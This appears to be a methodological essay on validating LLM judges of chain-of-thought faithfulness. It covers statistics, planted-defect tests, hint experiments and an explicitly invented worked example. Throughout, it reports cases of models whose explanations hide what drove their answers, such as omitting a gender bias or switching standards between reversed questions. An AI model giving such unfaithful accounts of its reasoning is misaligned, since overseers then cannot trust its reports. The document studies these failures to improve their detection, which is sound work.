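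The correctness of the answer may also have affected the labels. The experts called the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people's ideas of what a model should do can influence their view of what it did, and an argument for a wrong answer is usually less convincing. However, the experts were told not to grade correctness, and the gap may arise because models give less faithful explanations for answers they get wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* leaves it to future work to examine the models' internal states and check whether the visible signs match how the models reached their answers.

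### Plausible text and the threshold for acceptance

A judge and a human panel are more likely to make the same mistake if well-written text sways both in the same direction. Cai and colleagues measured this effect on judges in JUPE, their benchmark of answers to questions about images. The rate at which the 14 judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points when the answers came with a plain justification, and by 13.8 points when they came with chain-of-thought reasoning.

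A drop like this could mean that the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or that they became readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, that right answers give a stronger impression on average, and that the judge accepts an answer when the impression passes a threshold. The impressions from right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

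$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\bigr],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves, and is 0 for a judge that can't tell right from wrong. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the judge accepts more readily.

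The results for Gemma 3 12B, one of the open models, illustrate the calculation:

| Gemma 3 12B | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 46.9% | 21.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Discriminability, $d'$ | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.32 | −1.01 |

With the justification, Gemma distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but it accepted many more of both. Across the 14 judges, the criterion fell by an average of 0.39 with a plain justification and 0.45 with chain-of-thought reasoning. The average changes in $d'$ were +0.04 and +0.09, respectively, with 95% intervals running from roughly −0.2 to +0.3, so a modest change in either direction is still possible.

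Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two judges that resisted, rejected wrong answers 2 to 10 points more often with either kind of explanation. Gemini's criterion moved by about the same small amount when Cai and colleagues attached generic filler, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect. Luna's discriminability improved with both the explanations and the filler, but Luna became more likely to accept wrong answers on a separate set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore the better evidence that a strong judge can resist plausible text.

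The explanations that lowered the judges' threshold for acceptance were ones that people also found coherent. Four people rated a sample of the texts, without knowing where they came from, on how well each read as reasoning for the answer. Chain-of-thought and deliberately persuasive explanations averaged about 4.5 out of 5, while filler and explanations borrowed from other questions averaged about 1.9. Neither filler nor borrowed explanations made the judges more accepting, and the borrowed ones made all 14 judges stricter.

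Cai and colleagues didn't ask people to accept or reject the answers, so JUPE doesn't show that people and judges make the same errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites other studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, which suggests that explanations sway human raters in a similar way.

JUPE's judges graded answers rather than explanations, so an explanation could also be legitimate evidence. A judge of faithfulness usually has less to check an explanation against, because no image shows how a model reached its answer. So JUPE can't show how much plausible text would sway such a judge.

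### Questions that the text can settle

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies to judging whether a text matches the model's process. But much of a faithfulness study is reading, which people do well. If an experiment supplies the facts about the process and the judge only has to report what the text says, agreement with careful readers is the right test of the judge.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and no to the second in 126 of 200. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres on the first question, but on the second it argued that "south of" means little for places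 on different continents. Each argument can seem honest when read alone, and only comparing them shows that the model changed its standard to reach the same answer.

The judge in that study read one trace at a time and reported whether it supported yes, no or neither. The study then compared these labels between questions, so the judge didn't have to detect any of this itself. On 300 responses, its labels agreed with one author's at a kappa of 0.994. A newer judge gave the same label in 99.3% of cases on responses from three models. One human reader is usually a weak reference, but the question is so clear-cut that a second reader would probably have changed little.

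Whether the reasoning matches the final answer is nearly as clear. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images and had three judges decide whether a model's reasoning reached the same answer the model gave. Agreement is lower when the judge has to assess the argument's quality. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) asked judges whether the reasoning was a coherent and logical justification for the answer, and a small manual check found only fair alignment between the judges and people.

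| What the graders decided | Who the graders were | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer a trace supports | An author and a judge | 0.994 |
| Whether the reasoning's conclusion matches the final answer | Three judges | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Whether the reasoning coherently supports the answer | Several judges | 0.65 and 0.75 |
| Whether a model switched arguments between reversed questions | Two authors and a judge | 0.21 |

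The two middle rows show agreement only between judges, which means the questions are fairly clear to language models but not that people would answer them the same way. The last row comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who also had a judge sort 227 unfaithful pairs by the kind of unfaithfulness. The judge's kappa with the human labels was at most about 0.50 for any kind.

They describe the judge as very reliable at detecting whether a pair shows any such pattern, citing an F1 of 0.93. However, the published figures imply that people found a pattern in 193 of the 227 pairs, so a program that always answered yes would score 0.92. The judge agreed with people on 9 of the 34 pairs in which they found none. All the evidence here was in the text, so the judge's answers to text-only questions also need checking against human readers whenever the questions call for interpretation.

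Reading a model's reasoning is also better for detecting unfaithfulness than for establishing faithfulness. If the reasoning ends with B but the model answers A, the reasoning is at best an incomplete account of the answer. Even if they match, the model may have reached the answer another way. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) addresses this problem by having models fill in intermediate results, such as yes-or-no answers to parts of a fact-check, which determine the verdict by a fixed rule. A verdict that fits these results shows only that the model is consistent with itself, because it could have taken a shortcut from the original claim. The experimenters therefore change the intermediate results and check whether the model's verdict changes too, which would show that it depends on them.

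Zhao and colleagues say that they use "faithfulness" to mean consistency between reasoning and answer, and that they do not test the model's internal process. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* uses the same word for its measure of whether the reasoning coherently supports the answer. A reader who sees only the word and a high kappa could easily mistake either result for evidence about how the model reached its answers.

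Agreement with human raters is the right standard for judging what a text says, including whether it mentions a hint or presents the hint as a reason. It is also suitable when graders compare an explanation with a correct description obtained in some other way, as in Khan and colleagues' study of circuit explanations. Graders then only have to read and compare the two texts, because the correct description gives them the knowledge of the model that they lack.

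For plausibility, the panel has to resemble the explanation's intended readers. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that may convince a patient, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. A judge that agrees with patients would be a poor substitute for a panel of doctors. The paper also argues that several explanations can be valid for subjective questions, such as whether a message is hate speech. Comparing a judge with a single human explanation or an average grade would then hide differences between readers that are part of what the study set out to measure.

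## Testing judges against planted defects and model behaviour

Readers can't tell whether an explanation matches the process behind an answer, so researchers need an experiment to establish the right verdict. They can damage sound explanations and check whether a judge finds the damage. They can also alter part of a model's input, record how its answers change, and compare its explanation with that record. Either way, they can calculate a judge's detection and false positive rates.

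### Errors planted in checked solutions

Mittal and Arike built the C2-Faith benchmark from model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had already labelled every step of these solutions, and Mittal and Arike kept 450 in which every step was correct and moved the solution forward. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps but still looked plausible, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

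Three judges tried to detect the rewritten steps in two tasks. In the first, they saw the solution up to the rewritten step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and either gave the position of the faulty step or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false positives.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
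|---|---|---|---|
| One step: broken steps detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: error reported in a broken solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: error reported in a sound solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most broken steps, but it also flagged nearly three times as many sound ones as the other two judges. On whole solutions, the detection rates look high mainly because the judges reported errors so often. A judge that flags 40% of sound solutions will also flag many broken ones for the wrong reason, so the share of errors located exactly is the safer figure. If 10% of solutions in ordinary use contained an error, about 79% of the solutions o4-mini flagged would be sound.

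The judges found missing steps even harder to detect. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. A typical solution had 13 steps, eight of them in the middle part, so it lost six at the 70% level. At that level, the average scores were still 2.95 for GPT-4.1, 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 for o4-mini, less than a point below their scores with 10% deleted.

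The right score isn't obvious, because a random deletion may remove a step that any reader could fill in. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which rated the same solutions with access to the original text and the deleted steps. Its ratings averaged 2.17 at the highest level. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, but Mittal and Arike point out that o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level. This is some evidence that the reference didn't favour GPT-4.1 as a judge, though both models come from OpenAI. The small drop in the judges' own scores doesn't depend on the reference.

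C2-Faith tests logical support, although it calls this "faithfulness". The model that solved the problem never wrote the planted step, so the step doesn't misreport that model's reasoning. An intact solution could also be unfaithful, if the model remembered the answer from training and wrote the steps to justify it. A judge with a perfect score on this benchmark would be excellent at checking arguments, but it might still fail to recognise a false account of how a model reached its answer.

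The rates may also be too high for ordinary explanations, most of which are prose. The steps where o4-mini caught the error had about 70% more mathematical symbols for their length than the steps where it missed one. It caught 93% of swapped numbers but 81% of rewrites that changed more of the wording, though there were only 37 of those. However, all three judges date from 2025 and were given a single prompt per task. Current models are far better at mathematics and would probably do better here.

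### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

Intact and broken versions of the same text can also show what a judge responds to. Chen and colleagues, in their study of overclaiming in scientific claims, turned this into two measures. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on a text and $J(x')$ its verdict after an edit. Then

$$S = \Pr\bigl[J(x') = J(x)\bigr] \text{ for edits that leave the construct unchanged},$$

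$$R = \Pr\bigl[J(x') \neq J(x)\bigr] \text{ for edits that change it}.$$

$S$ and $R$ come from separate sets of edits, so neither limits the other and a study needs both. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. A judge that reverses its verdict at random, with one probability for harmless edits and another for important ones, can produce any combination in between. If it reacts equally often to both kinds of edit, $R = 1 - S$, which is a useful baseline.

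The important edits made a claim wider, for instance by extending it from one river basin to all basins, or stronger, for instance by removing "may". The harmless ones changed the format, tone or word order. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether each edit took the claim further beyond its evidence. Chen and colleagues used only the edits that most of the three said had the intended effect. The seven judges gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts. They chose each judge's cut-off so that $S$ was at least 0.90, because moving the cut-off improves one measure and worsens the other.

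The averages given earlier were $S = 0.945$ and $R = 0.319$. The average $R$ is well above the baseline of 0.055, so the judges did respond to overclaiming, though they missed most of it. $R$ ranged from 0.093 to 0.561 across judges, most of which were small, inexpensive models. The judges detected wider claims more often (0.383) than stronger ones (0.262). Some of the failures may come from the cut-off, since a judge can lower its score for an edited claim, but not by enough to cross the cut-off.

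Nobody has to limit this design to scientific claims. Here are possible edits for the chemistry example, in which a professor's opinion and an answer key led a model to answer B:

| Construct | Edit that should not change the verdict | Edit that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the professor's opinion | "The professor recommended B, so I chose it" becomes "I chose B on the professor's recommendation" | It becomes "The professor recommended B, but I chose it for its boiling point" |
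| Logical support | Join two short steps into one sentence | Replace "lowest boiling point" with "highest boiling point" |
| Completeness | Shorten the text but keep both hints | Remove the answer key and keep the length the same |
| Faithfulness, when the judge also sees test results | List the test results in a different order | Keep the text, but change the result for the hint it names from "affected the answer" to "no effect" |

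The edit in the bottom-right cell leaves the explanation unchanged, because faithfulness depends on the model as well as the text. A judge that gives the same verdict before and after the edit is grading only the text.

Supposedly harmless edits need checking too. Chen and colleagues had to drop both kinds of edit that added length, because the three people disagreed too often about whether the additions changed the claim. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", added a claim the evidence didn't support. Padding an explanation to test for length bias could also add a reason the original didn't give.

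### Changing a factor and checking whether the explanation names it

Researchers can find out what a model's answer depends on by changing one factor in the question and asking again. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 attempts. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of attempts. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

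They measure a factor's effect by how far the distribution of answers shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_y$ is the share of answers $y$ to the original question and $q_y$ the share after the change, the effect is

$$\sum_y q_y \ln\frac{q_y}{p_y} = 0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} = 0.42$$

for gender, and it would be 0 if the answers had stayed the same. If a factor has several alternative values, the method averages over them. It then takes the share of explanations that present each factor as an influence, and defines faithfulness as the correlation between effects and shares across all the factors in a question. Suppose skills and traits had an effect of 0.15 and age 0.05, and the explanations cited them 84% and 67% of the time. With gender at 0.42 and 0%, the correlation would be −0.90, so the explanations would cite most often the factors that mattered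 less.

A correlation computed from three factors is very unstable. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model to the whole data set, so that the estimates for each question also draw on data from questions with similar factors. On questions about social bias, they found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of both social bias and safety measures.

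Cheah, Siegel and colleagues use a simpler version with yes-or-no values in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They insert a word or phrase into a question, then record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model attributes this to helpfulness. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer to wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

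The score, called Phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention over a whole data set. Suppose an insertion changes the answer in 40 of 200 cases, and the explanations mention it in 30 of those 40 and in 20 of the other 160:

$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 140 - 10 \times 20}{\sqrt{40 \times 160 \times 50 \times 150}} = 0.58.$$

Many hint studies count only the cases in which the answer changed, and would report 75% here. A model that mentioned every inserted word would score 100% by that measure but 0 on Phi-CCT, because its explanations would not show which words mattered.

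### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that describes a model's reasons should also help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Five other models each saw a question, the answer and a similar question that differed in one or two details. They predicted the answer to the similar question twice, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

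$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. But among the ten models with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

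Some of the misleading cases may be due to chance. Each model answered each question only once, and a model that answers inconsistently will sometimes contradict even an accurate explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for some, but less than half, of the shortfall from 100%.

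A larger doubt is whether the gain comes from what an explanation reveals about the particular model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. They take the consistent difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is reasonable, but about nine tenths of the gain remained after the swap. The models may share many of their reasons, which would make the substituted explanations largely accurate, or any sensible remark about heart disease may help a predictor guess what a sensible model would answer.

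Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, argue that tests on familiar data sets of this kind can fail to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the model. They instead used a computer game with three trained players that had unusual preferences, such as hoarding items or avoiding attacking monsters. A language model wrote explanations of the players' decisions. An evaluator model derived predictions from each explanation, and the researchers ran the player to check the predictions.

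Explanations that the language model wrote without checking scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 14% of their predictions were right. When Kim and colleagues had the system test its claims on the player and remove the ones that failed, 46% of the predictions were right, while fluency and relevance hardly changed. A judge of fluency or relevance could therefore barely have told the two sets of explanations apart. The percentages depend on the evaluator, which wrote different tests for each explanation, so the tests may have been easier for cautious explanations.

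### Turning experiments into labels for a judge

The tests so far measure explanations. To use them on a judge, researchers need a label for each explanation, which a hint experiment can supply:

| Did the hint affect the answer? | Does the text give it as a reason? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sound on this factor |
| Yes | No | Unfaithful: omits an influence |
| No | Yes | Unfaithful: claims an influence it didn't have |
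| No | No | Sound on this factor |

The judge grades the same explanations without seeing the labels, and comparing its grades with the labels gives its detection and false positive rates. Reporting the two unfaithful groups separately is useful because a judge may be good at spotting invented reasons but poor at spotting missing ones.

The meaning of a result depends on what the judge is shown. If the prompt reports that the hint changed the answer, a good result shows only that the judge can read that report and compare it with the explanation. If the judge gets only the question, answer and explanation, the test is whether unfaithful explanations can be recognised from those alone. A high detection rate in the first, easier condition doesn't carry over to users who have no experimental record.

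One run with the hint and one without are not enough to show that the hint influenced the model's answer. A model that picks B or C at random will change its answer half the time even if the hint does nothing. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating single outputs as definitive. If the model chose B in 3 of 20 runs without the hint and 16 of 20 with it, that would be clear evidence of influence.

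Even then, the label for a single explanation can be wrong. If the hint only ever pushes the model towards B, the model would have chosen B anyway in about 3 of those 16 runs. An explanation from one of those runs may be right to leave the hint out, even though it is labelled "unfaithful", so a perfect judge would appear to miss about 19% of the defects in this group.

The test also requires labelling whether each explanation gives the hint as a reason. Matton and colleagues use a language model for this step. If the same model is later the judge under test, its reading errors will affect both the labels and its verdicts, and it will look more accurate than it is. Human readers can label the explanations reliably, or at least check a sample of the labels.

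Prediction tests give weaker labels for individual explanations. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79% with explanations, they may have made no difference to most predictions, and a prediction that would have been correct anyway is little evidence about the explanation. To label each explanation, researchers would need to test it with several altered questions. They could then check whether the judge's scores rise with the improvement in prediction. One altered question per explanation is enough to compare the average improvement for explanations the judge rates highly with the average for those it rates poorly.

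### Models whose reasons are known

A faithfulness test can be wrong, so it needs checking on cases where the reasons for a model's answer are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by editing what a model treats as true. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edit one version of the model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the Berlin version and unfaithful for the London version.

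A metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher, so guessing gives 50%. In the first version of the paper, all seven metrics tested often did no better than chance. They included a test that inserts random words and a test of predicting the model's answer. The prediction test used the original question, whereas Mayne and colleagues use an altered one. The scoring rule may explain some of the poor results, because it counts a tie as a failure. Yes-or-no metrics produce many ties, and Zaman and Srivastava found that metrics with continuous scores performed better.

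The same pairs would make a hard test for a judge. Someone who sees only the question, the answer and the two explanations cannot tell whether the model holds the Berlin belief or the London one. If the model holds each belief equally often, any judge limited to the text will be right half the time, however capable it is. The labels depend on the edits working, however, since a model that never adopted the new belief could have other reasons for its answer. Most of the edits were statements in the prompt, and the researchers wrote the main set of explanations to fit them, so the pairs may not resemble what models write on their own.

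*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) labels the faithfulness of 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models without editing the models. It uses 13 tasks designed so that the output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have made. Most existing metrics scored close to chance against these labels. The best one ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one 70% of the time, and the best result for single steps was 59%. Neither result was consistent across settings. A low correlation between a judge and one of these metrics is therefore weak evidence against the judge, and labels from tasks like these 13 are a better standard where the task allows them.

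### How far an external criterion reaches

Experimenters know which defects and hints they planted, but these may not resemble the defects that matter in use. An error that a model inserts on request can be easier to spot than one that arises when a model justifies a wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues argue that newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. A judge should also be tested on a sample of naturally occurring failures, even if there are too few to give a precise rate.

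Each intervention also tests only the factor it changes. An explanation can correctly mention the professor's influence and still be wrong about everything else. If the professor's opinion and the answer key would each have been enough to make the model answer B, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, and both look irrelevant. Changing two details at a time, as Mayne and colleagues do, can reveal some of these cases.

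Factors are also hard to change in isolation. In the nurse example, one of GPT-3.5's explanations took the candidate's age of 54 as a sign of experience. Changing the age changes the implied experience, and researchers have to decide whether an explanation that cites experience counts as citing age.

Success with one kind of factor may not extend to another. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models to mention insertions that affected their answers, and Phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Training on random words carried over only weakly to statements of the user's opinion in one model, and not in the other. Training on user opinions didn't carry over to random words in either model. Sun and colleagues similarly found that training a model for one faithfulness test did not always improve its score on another.

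Those studies trained models to explain themselves, but a judge's ability to detect omitted factors could be just as specific. A judge that catches explanations that omit a professor's influence may do so because it has learned to look for deference, and could still miss a model's reliance on metadata. Separate detection rates for each type of factor would show this gap, which an average could hide.

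## A validation study worked through with numbers

The study in this section and all its counts are invented. A team has 300 explanations from two models, and a hint experiment of the kind described earlier has shown that 60 of them are unfaithful. Three people read each question, answer and explanation, and flag the explanation if they think it misreports how the model reached its answer. An explanation counts as flagged if at least two of them flag it. Two LLM judges get the same materials and the same instruction to flag misreporting. The team wrote Judge A's prompt by comparing its verdicts with people's on other explanations, and Judge B's by comparing its verdicts with experimental labels.

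| | Flagged | Rightly | Wrongly | Flags shared with the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 18 | 12 | |
| Judge A | 30 | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| Judge B | 72 | 48 | 24 | 20 |

Judge A and the people agree on 24 flags and on 264 explanations that neither flagged, which is 288 of 300, or 96%. Judge B and the people agree on 20 flags and on 218 explanations that neither flagged, which is 238 of 300, or 79%. Correcting for chance gives kappas of 0.78 for Judge A and 0.29 for Judge B. A team would choose Judge A on these figures alone, but Judge B does better against the experimental labels.

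| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa with the people | | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Kappa with the experimental labels | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 27% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 53% | 67% |

Judge A agrees with the human raters largely because it misses the same unfaithful explanations. Judge B flags 52 explanations that the raters don't, and all 52 would count as errors if the raters' verdicts were the standard. But the raters caught only 18 unfaithful explanations, so at least 30 of the 52 flags must be correct.

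Judge A suits a team that wants to know which explanations readers will object to, such as one choosing between two ways of presenting them, though the judge would still have to pass a replacement test on the individual raters' grades. Judge B suits screening for unfaithful explanations. If the team ran an experiment on each of the 72 explanations that Judge B flags, it would find 48 of the 60 unfaithful ones, whereas 72 explanations picked at random would contain about 14. A third of Judge B's flags are wrong, so a flag alone is not enough to conclude that an explanation is unfaithful.

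Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a similar split in real data. They used 348 pairs of English sentences, each with one sentence meant to be acceptable and one meant not to be. In 19 doubtful pairs, at most half of about 20 raters chose the intended sentence. Three LLMs asked to pick the better sentence agreed with the majority of raters on 93.7% to 95.3% of all pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the LLMs caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs, while a single person caught 47%. The gap was much smaller in a French set with 112 doubtful pairs, where the LLMs caught 38% to 46% and a single person caught 50%.

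The LLMs' false alarms were also a problem. Among pairs that people supported, ten small language models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Tang and Qu's main LLM filter flagged than on those it accepted. Removing everything the filter flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points. A team that uses a judge to clean up a test set of explanations could inflate scores in the same way.

### Choosing the sample

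With 60 unfaithful explanations, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 17% to 39% for Judge A and from 68% to 88% for Judge B. That sample is large enough to tell these two judges apart, but not to tell Judge B from one that catches 75%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 250 unfaithful explanations, which at this study's base rate means a random sample of about 1,250 explanations.

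These intervals assume that the explanations are independent. Suppose instead that the 60 come from 20 questions, with three explanations each. A judge that catches one unfaithful explanation for a question will often catch the other two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such data. These treat the items in a group as anything from fully independent to a single observation, depending on how strongly their scores correlate. As with repeated votes by one judge, if the results within each group correlate at 0.5, three explanations count as only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. The 60 then count as 30, and Judge B's interval widens to between 63% and 90%.

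The explanations in the validation set must also be new to whoever wrote the prompt. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) counts it as tuning even if someone only glances at the disagreements and then makes a small change to the wording. The judge then fits the labelled items better than it will fit others, so its measured error rates are too low. In the invented study, the team should split the material by question, so that no question has explanations in both the tuning set and the validation set.

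### Errors that depend on who wrote the explanation

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had people produce images, job-application messages and comic acronyms with help from GPT or Claude models. GPT-5 graded the results from 1 to 5, and three people graded a sample on the same rubric.

| Outputs made with | GPT-5's average | Human average | Difference |
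|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.16 |

The excess was twice as large for GPT outputs as for Claude outputs, so it widened the gap between them, whereas a constant excess would have left the gap unchanged. People rated the GPT outputs 0.12 points higher than the Claude outputs, and GPT-5 rated them 0.29 points higher. The unequal excess could be due to chance (p = 0.07). So could the difference in the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, which was 0.18 for GPT outputs and 0.48 for Claude outputs. Morabito and colleagues' conclusions don't depend on comparing the two families, but a study that did compare them would need a larger sample to rule out the bias.

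Evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. In Khan and colleagues' study of circuit explanations, the GPT judge scored descriptions of components lower than the other judge did, including those written by GPT. On descriptions of the whole task, each judge scored its own model five or six points out of 100 higher than the other judge did, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that a higher score for a judge's own family may also reflect better work. Trusted labels for the same outputs can distinguish favouritism from better work, which a comparison between judges alone can't do.

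The invented study shows how much such errors can matter. Suppose each model wrote 150 of the explanations and 30 of each model's are unfaithful, so the models are equally faithful. Judge B's results divide like this:

| | Model X | Model Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanations caught | 27 of 30 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Sound explanations flagged | 18 of 120 (15%) | 6 of 120 (5%) | 24 of 240 (10%) |
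| All flags | 45 of 150 (30%) | 27 of 150 (18%) | 72 of 300 (24%) |

Judge B makes Model X look far less faithful than Model Y, and an ordinary significance test on the flags gives a p-value of about 0.015. This result is false, but the overall error rates don't reveal that. The validation sample therefore has to include every model whose explanations the judge will grade, with enough unfaithful explanations from each. Thirty per model is a small sample, since the intervals for the two detection rates (74% to 97% and 52% to 83%) overlap.

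High agreement with the reference labels does not remove this danger. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 5%. With grades on a rating scale, the risk was highest at agreement between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little random noise, so a test easily detects any remaining bias.

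### Correcting a reported rate

Judge B flags 24% of the explanations, although only 20% are unfaithful. If its error rates are known, the team can work back from the first figure to the second. Let $q$ be the share it flags, $se$ its detection rate (also called sensitivity), $sp$ its specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate, and $\pi$ the true share of unfaithful explanations. Flags come from unfaithful explanations that it catches and sound ones that it flags by mistake, so

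$$q = se\,\pi + (1-sp)(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{q + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}.$$

For Judge B this gives (0.24 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14/0.70 = 20%. This result is guaranteed to be correct because the error rates come from the same 300 explanations. The formula is useful for new explanations. If Judge B grades 3,000 more and flags 17% of them, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.70, or 10%, so the raw figure was 70% too high.

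*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. Judge B's raw rate overstates the share of unfaithful explanations when the true share is below one third, and understates it when the true share is higher.

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in the error rates. With $n$ new explanations, and a validation set of $m_1$ unfaithful and $m_0$ sound ones, its variance is approximately

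$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{sp(1-sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{se(1-se)}{m_1}}{(se+sp-1)^2}.$$

For the 3,000 explanations, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. About 80% of the variance comes from the false positive rate, because most of the new explanations are sound and a small error in that rate applies to all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using a small pilot to choose the mix of labelled items. In this example, the interval would be narrowest with nearly seven sound explanations for every unfaithful one. A team that wants a precise detection rate needs a larger share of unfaithful explanations, so it should decide which figure matters more before paying for labels.

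The correction fails for a judge that flags at random, because $se + sp - 1 = 0$ and the formula divides by zero. Judge A's denominator is 0.21, close enough to zero that an error of one point in the share it flags moves the corrected rate by 4.8 points, compared with 1.4 for Judge B. The formula can also return impossible values. If Judge B flagged 8% of a new set, the corrected rate would be −3%. That could be chance, or Judge B's false positive rate might be lower on the new explanations than on the old ones.

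Borrowed error rates are more dangerous because the result can look reasonable. Correcting both models in the invented study with Judge B's overall rates gives 29% for Model X and 11% for Model Y, a gap of 17 points (calculated before rounding), compared with 12 in the raw flags. Correcting with each model's own rates gives 20% for both: (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) for Model X and (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) for Model Y.

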